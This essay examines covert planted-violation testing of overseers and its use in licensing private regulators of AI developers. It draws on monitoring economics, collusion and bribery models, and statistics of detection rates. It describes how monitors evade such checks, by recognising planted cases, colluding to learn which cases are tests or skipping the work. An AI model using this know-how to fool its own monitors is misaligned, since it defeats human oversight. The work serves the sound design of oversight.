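# Covert testing of oversight bodies with planted violations

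## What a planted-violation test measures

A planted-violation test measures how often an overseer finds violations. An overseer is any person or body whose job is to find violations by others, such as an airport screener, a factory inspector, an ethics board, an auditor or a regulator. The tester deliberately creates a violation, presents it to the overseer as an ordinary case, and sees whether the overseer finds it. US government investigators have run such tests on airport checkpoints, licensing agencies and private ethics boards. Some scholars and legislators want government-licensed private companies to check AI developers, and the method may also suit this newer kind of overseer.

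Testers plant violations because an inspector's reports don't show how many violations the inspector missed. If an inspector goes through 100 cases and reports 5 violations, there may have been only 5, or there may have been 50, of which the inspector missed 45. The inspector's superiors receive the same report either way. If the number rises the next year, they can't tell from the reports whether the inspector has become more careful or there are more offenders.

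*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) shows that the problem gets worse once offenders react to the inspector. In its simplest example, people know the probability p that the inspector will catch them if they offend, and the share who offend falls in a straight line as p rises. With a fine of 1, the share of people who offend is 1 − p, and the share whom the inspector catches is p(1 − p). In a population of 100, an inspector with p = 0.2 faces 80 offenders and catches 16 of them. An inspector with p = 0.8 faces only 20 offenders and also catches 16. An authority that sees 16 catches therefore cannot tell whether the inspector deters most offending or misses most of it.

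This also undermines the obvious incentive of paying inspectors for each catch. In the example, catches peak at 25 per 100 people, when p is 0.5. An inspector who cares only about pay and effort will reach any number of catches with the least effort possible, so no reward based on the count can push p above 0.5, and at least half of the population keeps offending. Doubling the fine does not help, because the peak moves down to p = 0.25, where half of the population still offends. An inspector who strongly wants to keep offences down will work harder than that, but Buechel and Muehlheusser find that a bounty makes such an inspector ease off, because more catches would then require more offenders.

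A school authority that sees only the grades a school awards cannot tell good teaching from generous marking. Many German states have responded with compulsory state-wide tests, whose results do not depend on the school's own judgment. Planting violations provides a similar check for an authority that has to rely on an inspector's count, because the tester knows how many violations were planted.

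### Detection rates, false alarms and recognition

The detection rate is the share of planted violations that the overseer finds. If testers plant 20 faults and the overseer reports 12 of them, the rate is 60%. This number is easy to game on its own, because an overseer that reports every case as a violation scores 100%. Testers therefore also need the false alarm rate, the share of sound cases that the overseer wrongly reports as violations, which they can measure by including cases they know to be sound. *EnvOS* (2026), which describes a system for auditing AI agents that operate computers, reports both kinds of error for one trial. The system accepted 12 of 39 deliberately corrupted items as clean and rejected 3 of 16 sound ones. Some cases could end without a clear verdict, so the other 27 corrupted items were not all detections. Nineteen of the expected verdicts were also in dispute,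 so testers cannot assume that their own answer key is correct.

The base rate is the share of all cases before an overseer that contain a violation. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the overseer will report a share bd + (1 − b)f of its cases. Outsiders normally see only this share, which many combinations of b, d and f could produce. A test with planted cases provides estimates of d and f, which can be used to estimate b. For example, if an overseer reports 50 of 1,000 real cases, and testing puts its detection rate at 50% and its false alarm rate at 1%, then about 82 of the 1,000 cases contained violations. The overseer caught 41 of them and missed 41, and its other 9 reports were false alarms. The calculation assumes that planted violations are about as hard to find as real ones, which testers can rarely prove.

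A planted-violation test also depends on the overseer treating planted cases like any others. In a covert test, the overseer does not know that the case before it is planted, whereas in an announced test it knows it is being tested, even if it does not know the answer. An announced test therefore measures what an overseer can do when it is trying. An overseer that fails one is unlikely to do better on an ordinary day, but a pass is much weaker evidence about ordinary days. In a covert test, the overseer may still know that some of its cases this year will be planted, as long as it cannot tell which ones.

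A planted-violation test can be distorted by recognition, which occurs when the overseer realises, from something other than the violation itself, that a case is planted. For example, a fake licence application might give an address that does not exist. Suppose a tester plants 40 violations, and the overseer recognises 10 of them as tests and reports all 10. It finds 15 of the remaining 30. The tester will record 25 catches out of 40, or 63%, even though the overseer finds only half of the violations it does not recognise as tests.

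### Where an overseer can fail

An overseer may fail to notice a violation, notice it but not report it, or report it without anyone acting on the report. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat failed in all three ways. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which heavily polluting factories hire and pay private auditors, who are supposed to visit three times a year, take readings and send a report to the state pollution board. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). That was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them and could not notice the pollution they hadn't measured. Independent readings showed that 29% of audits falsely reported a factory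 as below the legal limit, often only just below. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement, and its review of them was mostly a formality.

The 29% does not distinguish auditors who never measured from auditors who measured and then wrote down something else. A planted violation has the same limitation if the tester sees only the final report. If inspectors notice 80% of planted faults and report half of those, the tester will measure a detection rate of 40%. The tester may well prescribe better training, even though the inspectors noticed most of the faults they didn't report.

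The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 show why the difference matters. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) recounts press reports that people inside Boeing had identified safety problems in the aircraft's software and that their managers discouraged them from reporting these. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of its oversight to Boeing. In 2012, government investigators had substantiated complaints that FAA managers were ignoring or overriding their own staff's efforts to hold the company accountable. Better detection would not have fixed either problem, so a tester has to decide beforehand what will count as a catch, and ideally will look at the overseer's working notes as well as its verdict.

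### Other ways to check an overseer

The Gujarat researchers used re-examination, a second, independent check of real cases that the overseer has already decided, rather than planted violations. A technical agency went back to a random sample of factories, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Re-examination can show how often the overseer got real cases wrong, but it cannot reveal a fault that the second examiner also misses. Duflo and colleagues compare it with a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012), in which the authority changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. They consider the return visits a good substitute in their setting, where pollution varies by itself and anyone with the right instrument can measure it. Planting has an advantage when nobody can feasibly establish the truth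 about a real case, because the tester made the fault and knows it is there.

Inspecting an overseer's procedures can show whether its staff follow the prescribed steps, but not whether those steps find faults. In an international programme for medical devices, for instance, government bodies run "witnessed audits" to make sure private auditors complete their audits as required. These checks are useful as long as the prescribed steps are the right ones. According to Clark and Hadfield, a 2015 government inquiry found that the FAA's oversight had focused on checklists and minor paperwork errors at the expense of safety-critical systems.

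Counting later accidents can show which missed violations caused harm, but it can't reveal those that haven't caused any yet. It is also the slowest method, and it produces results only after people have been harmed.

Planting has its own weakness, because testers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. A high detection rate on those is some evidence that the overseer would catch other kinds, but how strong that evidence is depends on the overseer's methods. It would make sense to use both planting and re-examination where possible.

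### Private regulators for AI

In 2019, Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposed licensing private overseers of AI developers, a system they call regulatory markets. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the current version. In their model, government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars no higher than some threshold. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, develop their own methods of achieving those outcomes and apply to government for a licence. AI developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they may choose which one and may switch. The attraction is that governments struggle to hire people who understand AI systems well, whereas a market could draw money and engineers into building better tools for checking them.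 Some legislators have taken up related ideas, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot.

Developers in this market would compare private regulators on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark do not want private regulators to compete on quality, because every licence holder must already have shown that it achieves the outcomes government set. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on government being able to check this. If it cannot, developers will have reason to prefer a private regulator that misses problems, because it is cheaper and less troublesome. Hadfield and Clark warn of private regulators that "skimp on performance to win the business of targets". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this conflict of interest its main objection to current bills.

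The worry has a precedent in credit rating agencies, which grade the riskiness of bonds. They originally charged investors for ratings, but in the 1970s they began to charge the issuers of the bonds. Orange County in California held the highest possible rating a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and in 2008 whole classes of mortgage securities fell very quickly from the top grade to junk. Ratings can fail for reasons other than who pays, so an experiment in Gujarat provides better evidence. Researchers gave a random half of 473 factories an auditor whom the factory had not chosen and whose fee came from a central pool. They also told these auditors that each reading had a 20% chance of a follow-up check, and in the second year they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories cut their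 pollution. Because the changes were made together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the new way of paying.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want similar safeguards for AI: terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, other ways of paying auditors, and an official "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body would still need a way to tell a careful auditor from a lax one.

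For some risks, outcomes are not too hard to measure. Cars crash often enough that a government could compare the accident rates of developers under different private regulators. The most serious risks from AI are different because government hopes never to see the outcome even once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a private regulator lets through one dangerously flawed model a year, and that one such model in fifty leads to a visible disaster. Its first visible failure would come, on average, after fifty years. Until then, its record would look the same as that of a private regulator that caught everything. For the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark therefore propose that a group of experts judge whether a private regulator's work "warrants high confidence". Expert judgment is a reasonable place to start, but without a count of misses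 the experts would mostly be judging procedures.

Changing how regulators are paid doesn't solve the problem either. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets, compares bounties for each unsafe company that a private regulator catches with a payment that government withdraws if it discovers wrongdoing at the companies the regulator oversees. Bounties reward the number of catches, which is an ambiguous measure. The second scheme works only if government can discover what the private regulator missed. The model assigns each private regulator a detection rate, which is zero for the low-quality ones, but an actual government would have to find out what that rate is.

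Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar test for drones, in which governments "might stress test a regulator's procedures" by trying to break into the algorithms or data. Researchers also already build AI models with known faults. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), for example, reversed the effect of age in a model that predicts death. The question is whether a government could combine the two and learn a private regulator's detection rate by adding flawed AI models to its ordinary work without the regulator knowing which they are.

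## How planted violations give a monitor reason to look

Planting violations can change how an overseer works as well as measure it. If an overseer's pay depends on finding planted faults, it has to look for them, and if it cannot tell planted faults from real ones, it will look for the real ones too. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) turns this idea into a contract. Economists usually call an overseer a monitor, and Rahman's monitor is hard to manage because checking takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor saw.

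### The restaurant contract

Rahman (2010), the working-paper version of the article, opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the till herself. She hires Bob to count it every night and report any mismatch with that night's bills.

If Ann paid Bob a flat wage, he would have no reason to lie, but also no reason to count the till. Some economists had recommended flat pay for monitors, but their argument assumed that observing takes no effort, and it fails if observing takes any effort at all. If Ann instead paid a bonus for each mismatch Bob reported, he would report one every night without opening the till. If she paid the bonus for reporting no mismatch, he would report that every night. Both bonuses depend only on what Bob reports, and he can report anything without counting.

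In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till herself on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the till to find out which report will earn his wage.

The economists Alchian and Demsetz had earlier proposed making the monitor the owner of the business. Rahman objects that an owner who pays workers according to his own reports will be tempted to report that they did no work. The same objection applies to an overseer that sets its own tests, since Bob would learn nothing from counting a till he had raided himself.

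Rahman cites many real examples, including covert tests by the US Transportation Security Administration and Government Accountability Office. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers handed them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known. But Rahman mostly describes the planting, and rarely shows anyone's pay depending on the result the way Bob's does.

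### How large the rewards must be

Rahman's formal example has a worker, a monitor and a principal who employs both. With probability m, the principal privately asks the worker to work. Otherwise the principal asks him to shirk, which is the planted violation. The monitor does not know which instruction the worker received. Checking costs the monitor 1 and reveals what the worker did. The principal pays the monitor 1/m for correctly reporting "worked", 1/(1 − m) for correctly reporting "shirked", and nothing for a wrong report.

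Suppose m is 0.95, so the worker shirks on instruction in about 5 of every 100 shifts. A correct report of "worked" then earns about 1.05, and a correct report of "shirked" earns 20. A monitor who checks all 100 shifts receives 100 for the 95 working shifts and 100 for the 5 planted ones, and keeps 100 after subtracting 100 for the effort of checking. A monitor who never checks and always gives the same report, whether "worked" or "shirked", also keeps 100. Checking and guessing pay the same, so the monitor is only just willing to check. If the principal raises both rewards by 10%, the monitor keeps 120 by checking and 110 by guessing.

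The principal has to raise both rewards because they discourage different shortcuts. The reward of 20 for a correct "shirked" stops the monitor from passing everyone, and the reward of 1.05 for a correct "worked" stops him from accusing everyone. A tester therefore needs to reward correct reports on sound cases as well as on violations.

If m is 0.99, the rewards become about 1.01 and 100. The monitor's expected earnings don't change, but half of the payments now depend on one shift in 100. If a check takes $1,000 of staff time and one case in 100 contains a plant, catching the plant has to be worth at least $100,000 to the overseer. The tester could instead impose a $100,000 penalty for missing it, because the overseer can't influence which cases contain plants, and so only the difference between a right and a wrong report affects its behaviour.

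The principal also has to compare each report with the secret instruction. If he looked only at the overall pattern, a monitor who never checked could produce the expected pattern by reporting "shirked" on a random 5% of shifts, though these reports would catch only one planted shift in 20. Rahman (2009), an earlier draft, makes this point to show why pay must depend on the instruction.

This example assumes that checking always reveals the truth, but most real monitors are less reliable. Suppose instead that a careful check finds only half of the planted violations and never raises a false alarm. The monitor then earns half as many rewards for catches, so with plants in 5% of cases the reward for each catch has to rise from 20 to 40. The reward for correctly passing a sound case also has to rise, to about 2.1, or the monitor would do better by accusing everyone. A tester who overestimates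 how well careful checking works will set the rewards too low, and the monitor may sensibly decide not to check.

The principal can ask the monitor to check only one shift in ten, at random, and pay the worker 10 whenever a check finds him working as instructed. This averages 1 per shift, which is just enough if 1 is the least the worker would accept for working. In Rahman's model, the principal can get as close as he likes to having the worker always work and the monitor never check. But he cannot stop planting violations completely, because the monitor would then have no reason to check, and the worker would stop working.

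Rahman's answer to the question in his title avoids an endless chain of monitors, each checking the one before. The principal needs to worry only about shortcuts that would change the monitor's reports in some situation, because the principal can create that situation and refuse to pay for a wrong report. A shortcut that never changes the reports, whatever the workers do, is harmless because it reveals as much as proper checking. Different plants can expose different shortcuts, so no single plant has to expose them all. But the argument requires a principal who can create every relevant kind of violation. If a real tester plants only some kinds, the overseer may learn to look only for those.

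### Collusion, cost and real violations

Rahman acknowledges that his contract fails if the worker tells the monitor which instruction he received, because the monitor can then collect his reward without checking. He notes that the monitor need not believe such tips, and gives adjusted payments under which the worker gains nothing by telling the truth. But no payments in the two-person example can stop the monitor from buying the information. Rahman says that adding a second worker makes a collusion-proof arrangement possible.

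Large rewards make the secret more valuable. With plants in one case out of 100, a monitor who never checks would pay almost 100 to learn which case it is, compared with almost 20 when plants are five times as common. The secret is also easier to keep when fewer people know it. Ann can take money from the till without telling anyone, but a worker told to shirk knows about the plant. It therefore seems safer for testers to create faults themselves than to ask the business under inspection to do it.

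Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, calls Rahman's scheme "ingenious" but notes that it is vulnerable to corruption between the principal and the monitored worker. He then models whether adding more monitors would help. Each monitor investigates whether the previous one made a false accusation, and any monitor who finds wrongdoing can hide it in return for a bribe. If a culprit faces a fine of 100, he will pay up to 100 to avoid it, so the monitor's reward for exposing him must be at least that large. But a large reward tempts the monitor to make accusations without investigating. Deterring false accusations requires a still larger fine, which gives the monitor more reason to bribe the next one, and so on. Strulovici proves that truthful investigation is impossible in such a chain unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. The proof assumes that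 investigations sometimes fail and that monitors have no ethical motives, which is probably too pessimistic for most inspectorates. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on another layer of overseers to prevent bribery.

Rahman's own results also assume that payments can grow without limit, which he calls "arguably unrealistic". If payments have a ceiling, the monitor's expected loss of pay from not checking must still outweigh what it saves, so the simple example needs a minimum rate of planting. If catching a plant can be worth at most 20 times the cost of a check, at least one case in 20 must contain a plant. A monitor with little money to lose, or whose licence the government would never revoke, therefore needs to be tested more often.

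Planting more violations costs more. Ann keeps the money she takes, but a worker who shirks on instruction produces nothing. Rahman suggests that the principal could avoid this loss by asking for something harmless, such as a change in the colour of the worker's socks. A monitor who correctly reports the change has shown that he looked, but not that he would have recognised a violation, which a regulator will usually also want to know. Useful plants will therefore often have to resemble real faults closely enough to cost something to make and to be dangerous if they escape.

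Real violations are a further problem, and an important one for regulation. In Rahman's example, the worker follows his instructions, so a report of shirking on an unplanted shift must be wrong. But in the restaurant, a waiter might steal on a night when Ann took nothing. Bob would then count the till, honestly report the mismatch and lose his wage.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases contain plants, 19 of the other 950 contain real violations, and the rewards stay at 20 for flagging a plant and 1.05 for passing a case without one. An overseer who checks everything and reports truthfully earns 1,000 for the plants and 980 for the 931 sound cases, but nothing for the 19 real violations, because the tester's records show no plant there. After 1,000 in checking costs, it keeps 980. An overseer who passes everything without looking keeps 1,000, including about 20 for the real violations it missed. Under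 this contract, an overseer therefore earns slightly more by not looking, and the gap grows with the number of real violations.

The tester therefore cannot assume that a report on an unplanted case is wrong, and has to investigate it before deciding what to pay. In this example, the tester would investigate 19 cases rather than 950, which is manageable if someone can establish the truth about them. Paying the usual 1.05 for each confirmed violation brings the careful overseer back to 1,000, the same as the one who never looks. Raising all rewards slightly would put the careful overseer ahead, but a much larger payment for real violations would bring back the problem with bounties.

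### Monitors who give up

Rahman's monitor knows that he can find violations if he tries. Many overseers can't be so sure, especially if years pass without a detection. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models a monitor who doesn't know whether she is good or bad. Only a good monitor can detect violations, and she has to keep investing effort to stay good. She earns a reward for a detection, while the offender (the "agent" in the model) incurs a penalty.

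When violations continue without a detection, both sides become more confident that the monitor is bad. The offender breaks the rules more readily, and eventually the monitor stops investing because she no longer expects a reward. The offender gains from causing this, so he breaks the rules partly to find out how good the monitor is, which is in effect a covert test of his own.

In this model, a monitor with an excellent reputation also stops investing in her skills. Offenders are too afraid of her to break the rules, so she has nothing to find. Her skills decay until offending becomes worthwhile again. She keeps her skills up only at intermediate levels of confidence, and only if the reward for a detection is large enough relative to the cost. Marinovic and Szydlowski find that replacing monitors before they give up reduces violations, because offenders then gain less from wearing a monitor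 down.

The model does not include planted violations, but it suggests that their clearest benefit would be to give the highly rated monitor something to find even when real offenders stay away. In one extension, Marinovic and Szydlowski show that she may keep investing if her regular pay depends strongly enough on her reputation. Pay linked to test results could plausibly have the same effect.

Feedback could raise or lower the confidence of a monitor who doubts herself. Suppose 100 monitors each face one plant. Fifty are good and catch a plant half the time, and the other 50 never catch one. Twenty-five monitors catch the plant and learn that they are good. The other 75 miss it and should lower their confidence that they are good from 50% to 33%, even though 25 of them are good. Feedback alone does not raise average confidence, and it may make some capable monitors give up sooner.

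The consequences of a miss therefore matter. The closest case in the paper is a variant in which a bad monitor's misses can become public, she loses her job after the first public miss, and effort can turn a bad monitor into a good one. In this case, a monitor who doubts her ability makes that effort, while a confident one stops. The variant changes several assumptions at once, so it does not prove that feedback is the reason she keeps working. But it fits the common-sense view that a tester should follow a missed planted violation with training and another test, and should penalize repeated misses.

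A tester must also decide whether to publish the results. *Monitor Reputation and Transparency* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2018) studies a regulator who learns a monitor's quality and can disclose it to the market. Disclosing it immediately, or after a fixed delay, destroys the monitor's incentive to protect her reputation, because the market will learn her quality however hard she works. Disclosing it at random times can help. This is a weaker argument against publishing detection rates, because quality in that model is fixed from the start, while the result of a planted test depends partly on how hard the overseer looked. The model of monitors who give up provides a stronger reason for caution, because offenders in that model break the rules more once they know that a monitor is weak. A tester could give the overseer its results promptly and publish them later, after the overseer has had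 time to improve.

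## How many planted cases a detection rate needs

Luck can raise or lower a measured detection rate, so a tester should know how large that effect could be before publishing the rate or tying anyone's pay to it. Suppose an invented private regulator, Northgate, checks AI models before their release. A tester secretly gives it 20 models with planted flaws, and it catches 16. Its measured detection rate is 80%, but another 20 plants of the same kind might easily have produced 14 or 18 catches.

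Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. For 16 catches out of 20, the interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If Northgate's true rate were 56%, it would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or more. If its true rate were 94%, it would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or fewer. In symbols, the lower end L and the upper end U solve

P(X ≥ 16 | n = 20, p = L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ 16 | n = 20, p = U) = 0.025

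where X is the number of catches in n plants, each of which Northgate catches with probability p. Intervals calculated in this way, which statisticians call exact or Clopper–Pearson intervals, contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests. The tester therefore can't tell whether Northgate misses 44% of such flaws or 6%.

### Sample sizes

To estimate a rate p to within a margin e on either side, a tester needs roughly

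n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

plants. For a rate around 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number to about 246.

A licensing authority may only want to know whether Northgate meets a minimum standard, such as catching 90% of flaws. The test that needs the fewest plants allows no misses. A regulator with a true rate of 90% catches n plants in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. If Northgate catches all 29, the authority can be 95% confident that its rate is at least 90%.

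Good regulators would often fail this test. One that catches 95% of flaws, well above the standard, would catch all 29 plants only 23% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number of plants to 46, and the same regulator would still pass only 32% of the time. Stricter standards quickly become impractical. The documentation for the Python statistics library `reliability` includes an example with a standard of 99.9%, which requires testing 2,995 items without a failure.

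Comparing two regulators takes more plants again, because luck affects both results. Suppose that Northgate catches 90% of flaws and a rival catches 70%. The number of plants that each needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 60. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. An exact test would need nearer 70 each. With only 20 plants each, the tester would detect even this large gap about a third of the time at best.

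### Control cases and the threshold for reporting

A regulator that flags everything would have caught all 20 planted violations, so the tester also needs control cases, which are models known to be sound. Suppose Northgate receives 20 of these and wrongly reports 2.

| | Northgate reports a flaw | Northgate passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw (20) | 16 catches | 4 misses |
| Sound control (20) | 2 false alarms | 18 correct passes |

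The false alarm rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%, so a tester who wants to estimate it precisely also needs many controls.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) shows how detection rates can mislead without controls. Mahmud had 12 AI models review computer chip designs, using 114 pairs of a faulty and a correct design written to the same specification. The models saw only one design at a time, so they couldn't find the fault by comparing the two. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs that the 12 wrongly rejected ranged from under 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 caught slightly more of the faults than Claude Haiku 5.5 (98% against 96.5%), but it rejected 59% of the correct designs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected fewer than 2%.

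Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two reasons for such differences. Sensitivity is how well an overseer can tell flawed cases from sound ones. The threshold is how suspicious it has to be before it reports a flaw. If H is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the standard measures are

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F) and threshold c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

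where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Northgate's 80% becomes 0.84 and its 10% becomes −1.28, so its sensitivity is 2.12. Its threshold is 0.22, and the positive number means that it leans slightly towards passing models. These measures assume that the overseer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for flawed and sound cases, which is usually only roughly true.

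If the authority demanded a detection rate of 95%, Northgate could comply by lowering its threshold, without getting any better at its job. At the same sensitivity, its false alarm rate would rise from 10% to about 32%. The threshold can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it, since people tend to report less when violations are rare. In Mahmud's data, sensitivity is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 3.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which fits their overall accuracy much better than their detection rates do.

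An overseer that flags many cases will catch some planted flaws for the wrong reason. Mahmud checked the AI reviewers' explanations and found that they named the real fault in 94% of their catches. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. A tester should therefore count a catch only if the overseer identifies the planted flaw, or something close to it.

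Mahmud's answer key also contained mistakes at first. In six of his original 120 pairs, the "faulty" design worked properly and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the apparent misses, so he removed them. Establishing that an AI model is sound is probably even harder, and a tester may have to settle for controls in which several independent teams have found no fault.

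### Estimating the flaws that nobody planted

In defect seeding, software engineers use planted flaws to estimate how many unplanted ones a search has missed. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM. It traces the method to biologists, who estimate the size of fish and animal populations by marking some individuals and seeing how many turn up in a later catch.

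Suppose that Northgate, in the period when it caught 16 of the 20 planted flaws, also found 8 natural flaws in real models. If it catches natural flaws at the same rate as planted ones, the 8 are about 80% of the total:

natural flaws in all = natural flaws found × planted ÷ planted flaws found = 8 × 20 / 16 = 10

Northgate has therefore missed about 2 natural flaws. That estimate depends on the detection rate, which has an interval of 56% to 94%. The total would be about 14 at 56% and between 8 and 9 at 94%. Luck in which natural flaws Northgate found would widen the range further.

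The Air Force report also describes a version without planting, in which two people search the same program independently. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25, and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 5 = 100. With numbers this small, the estimate depends heavily on luck, since an overlap of 4 would give 125 and an overlap of 6 would give 83. A government could try this by having two private regulators review the same model. If both find the easy flaws and neither can find the hard ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low, but if they look in different places, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

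Seeding doesn't need a second searcher, but it still depends on planted and natural flaws being equally easy to find. If Northgate catches only 40% of natural flaws, the 8 it found imply a total of 20, and it has missed 12 rather than 2. If natural flaws are easier to find than planted ones, it may have missed none. One partial remedy in the report is to sort flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. Suppose Northgate caught all 10 easy plants and 6 of the 10 hard ones. If the 8 natural flaws it found were all easy, the estimate is that it missed none, but if they were all hard, the estimated total is about 13 and it missed 5. This works only if the tester can judge difficulty in advance.

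### Whether artificial faults resemble real ones

Software researchers have studied this assumption for decades, because they often test their tools on artificial faults. They usually create these faults automatically, for example by changing a plus to a minus or deleting a line.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared automatically generated faults with 38 real ones in a program from the European Space Agency. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and found that a set caught, on average, 75% of the generated faults and 77% of the real ones. The match is close, but it comes from a single program. In seven other programs with hand-written faults, the tests' average detection rate was 22 percentage points lower for those faults than for the generated ones.

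One reason is that the people who prepared the hand-written faults had discarded about 38% of their candidates for being too easy to catch. Someone testing a regulator could easily do the same by asking experts for subtle flaws and throwing out those that seem obvious. The planted flaws may then be harder to catch than real ones, which would make the regulator look worse than it is.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used a much larger sample of 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 automatically generated ones. They asked whether tests good enough to catch the generated faults would also catch the real one, and found that this was true for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have required new or stronger ways of generating faults, and no generated fault was a suitable stand-in for the remaining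 17%. A high score on artificial faults is therefore decent evidence about most real faults, but little evidence about roughly a quarter of them.

These results concern large collections of artificial faults, and a single artificial fault is a much poorer substitute for a real one. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad generated about 32,000 artificial faults on the same lines where programmers had fixed 144 real ones. Only 10% of the artificial faults set off exactly the same tests as the real fault, for the same reasons. About half of the real faults had at least one such match. A tester who can plant only a few violations should therefore choose them carefully rather than generate them at random.

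Artificial faults can also be too easy to find. For 42 of the chip designs, Mahmud had one fault inserted automatically and one real fault, made by an AI model that was trying to write a correct design. The 12 reviewers missed the real faults 28 times out of 504 and the automatic ones 9 times out of 504. He suggests that an automatic change leaves one visibly odd symbol, whereas a real fault sits in code that its writer meant to look right. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that the usual methods may produce too many simple arithmetic or logic errors and too few errors in algorithm design. Faults written by language models may be more realistic. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites earlier work in which such faults often made the same tests fail as real security holes did.

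The realism of a flaw planted in an AI model seems to depend on when the tester introduces it. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared two kinds of artificial fault in neural networks with real bugs from four public collections. Faults introduced before training, such as wrong labels in the data, behaved more like real bugs than faults made by altering a finished network. They also take much longer to create, because each one requires retraining the network. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that altering a finished network was about 60 to 150 times faster. Most testers would be unable to fully retrain a frontier model.

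Since the error can go in either direction, a tester can't correct for it by always adjusting the score up or always adjusting it down. The best approach is probably to recreate flaws that have occurred in practice. Just and colleagues obtained their real faults by undoing the fixes in corrected programs, and a tester could do something similar with an AI model whose developer had found and fixed a flaw. But a well-informed regulator might recognise a flaw that had already become public.

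### A dozen models a year

The example so far has assumed that the tester can send Northgate as many plants as it wants. Now suppose that Northgate reviews a dozen real frontier models a year, which is plausible because few companies make them. If the tester added 60 plants in one year, five of every six models Northgate saw would be fake. Northgate would notice, and the cost would be enormous. Even three plants a year would make up a fifth of its work, and reaching 29 plants at that rate would take almost ten years, while reaching 60 would take twenty.

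The simplest way to get enough cases is to combine results over several years. Northgate would receive 20 plants in just under seven years, but its staff, its methods and the AI models would change a great deal in that time. A regulator that detected 95% of plants in the first half of the period and 65% in the second would still average 80%, and the authority would learn about the decline late.

Combining results across regulators is faster. Five regulators with three planted cases each a year would provide 60 results in four years, enough to estimate how well the licensing system works as a whole. But an average of 80% could mean that all five catch 80%, or that four catch 90% and the other catches 40%, so the authority could not tell from the pooled figure whether one regulator was failing.

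Testers could also plant flaws in smaller units of work. If Northgate reads 500 transcripts of test conversations for each of 12 models a year, 60 planted transcripts would be only 1% of the 6,000 it reads. However, results for the same model are likely to be similar, because the same team reads its transcripts in the same week. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of plants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of plants in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. With 5 plants for each model and a ρ of 0.3, the 60 plants are equivalent to only about 27 independent ones.

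The bigger drawback is that a transcript test measures only part of the job. If Northgate's readers notice 90% of the bad transcripts, and its senior staff draw the right conclusion from 80% of those, only 72% lead to the right decision, but the transcript test would give a rate of 90%. The test would be most useful for checking that the routine reading gets done, and some whole-model plants would still be needed to test the final judgment.

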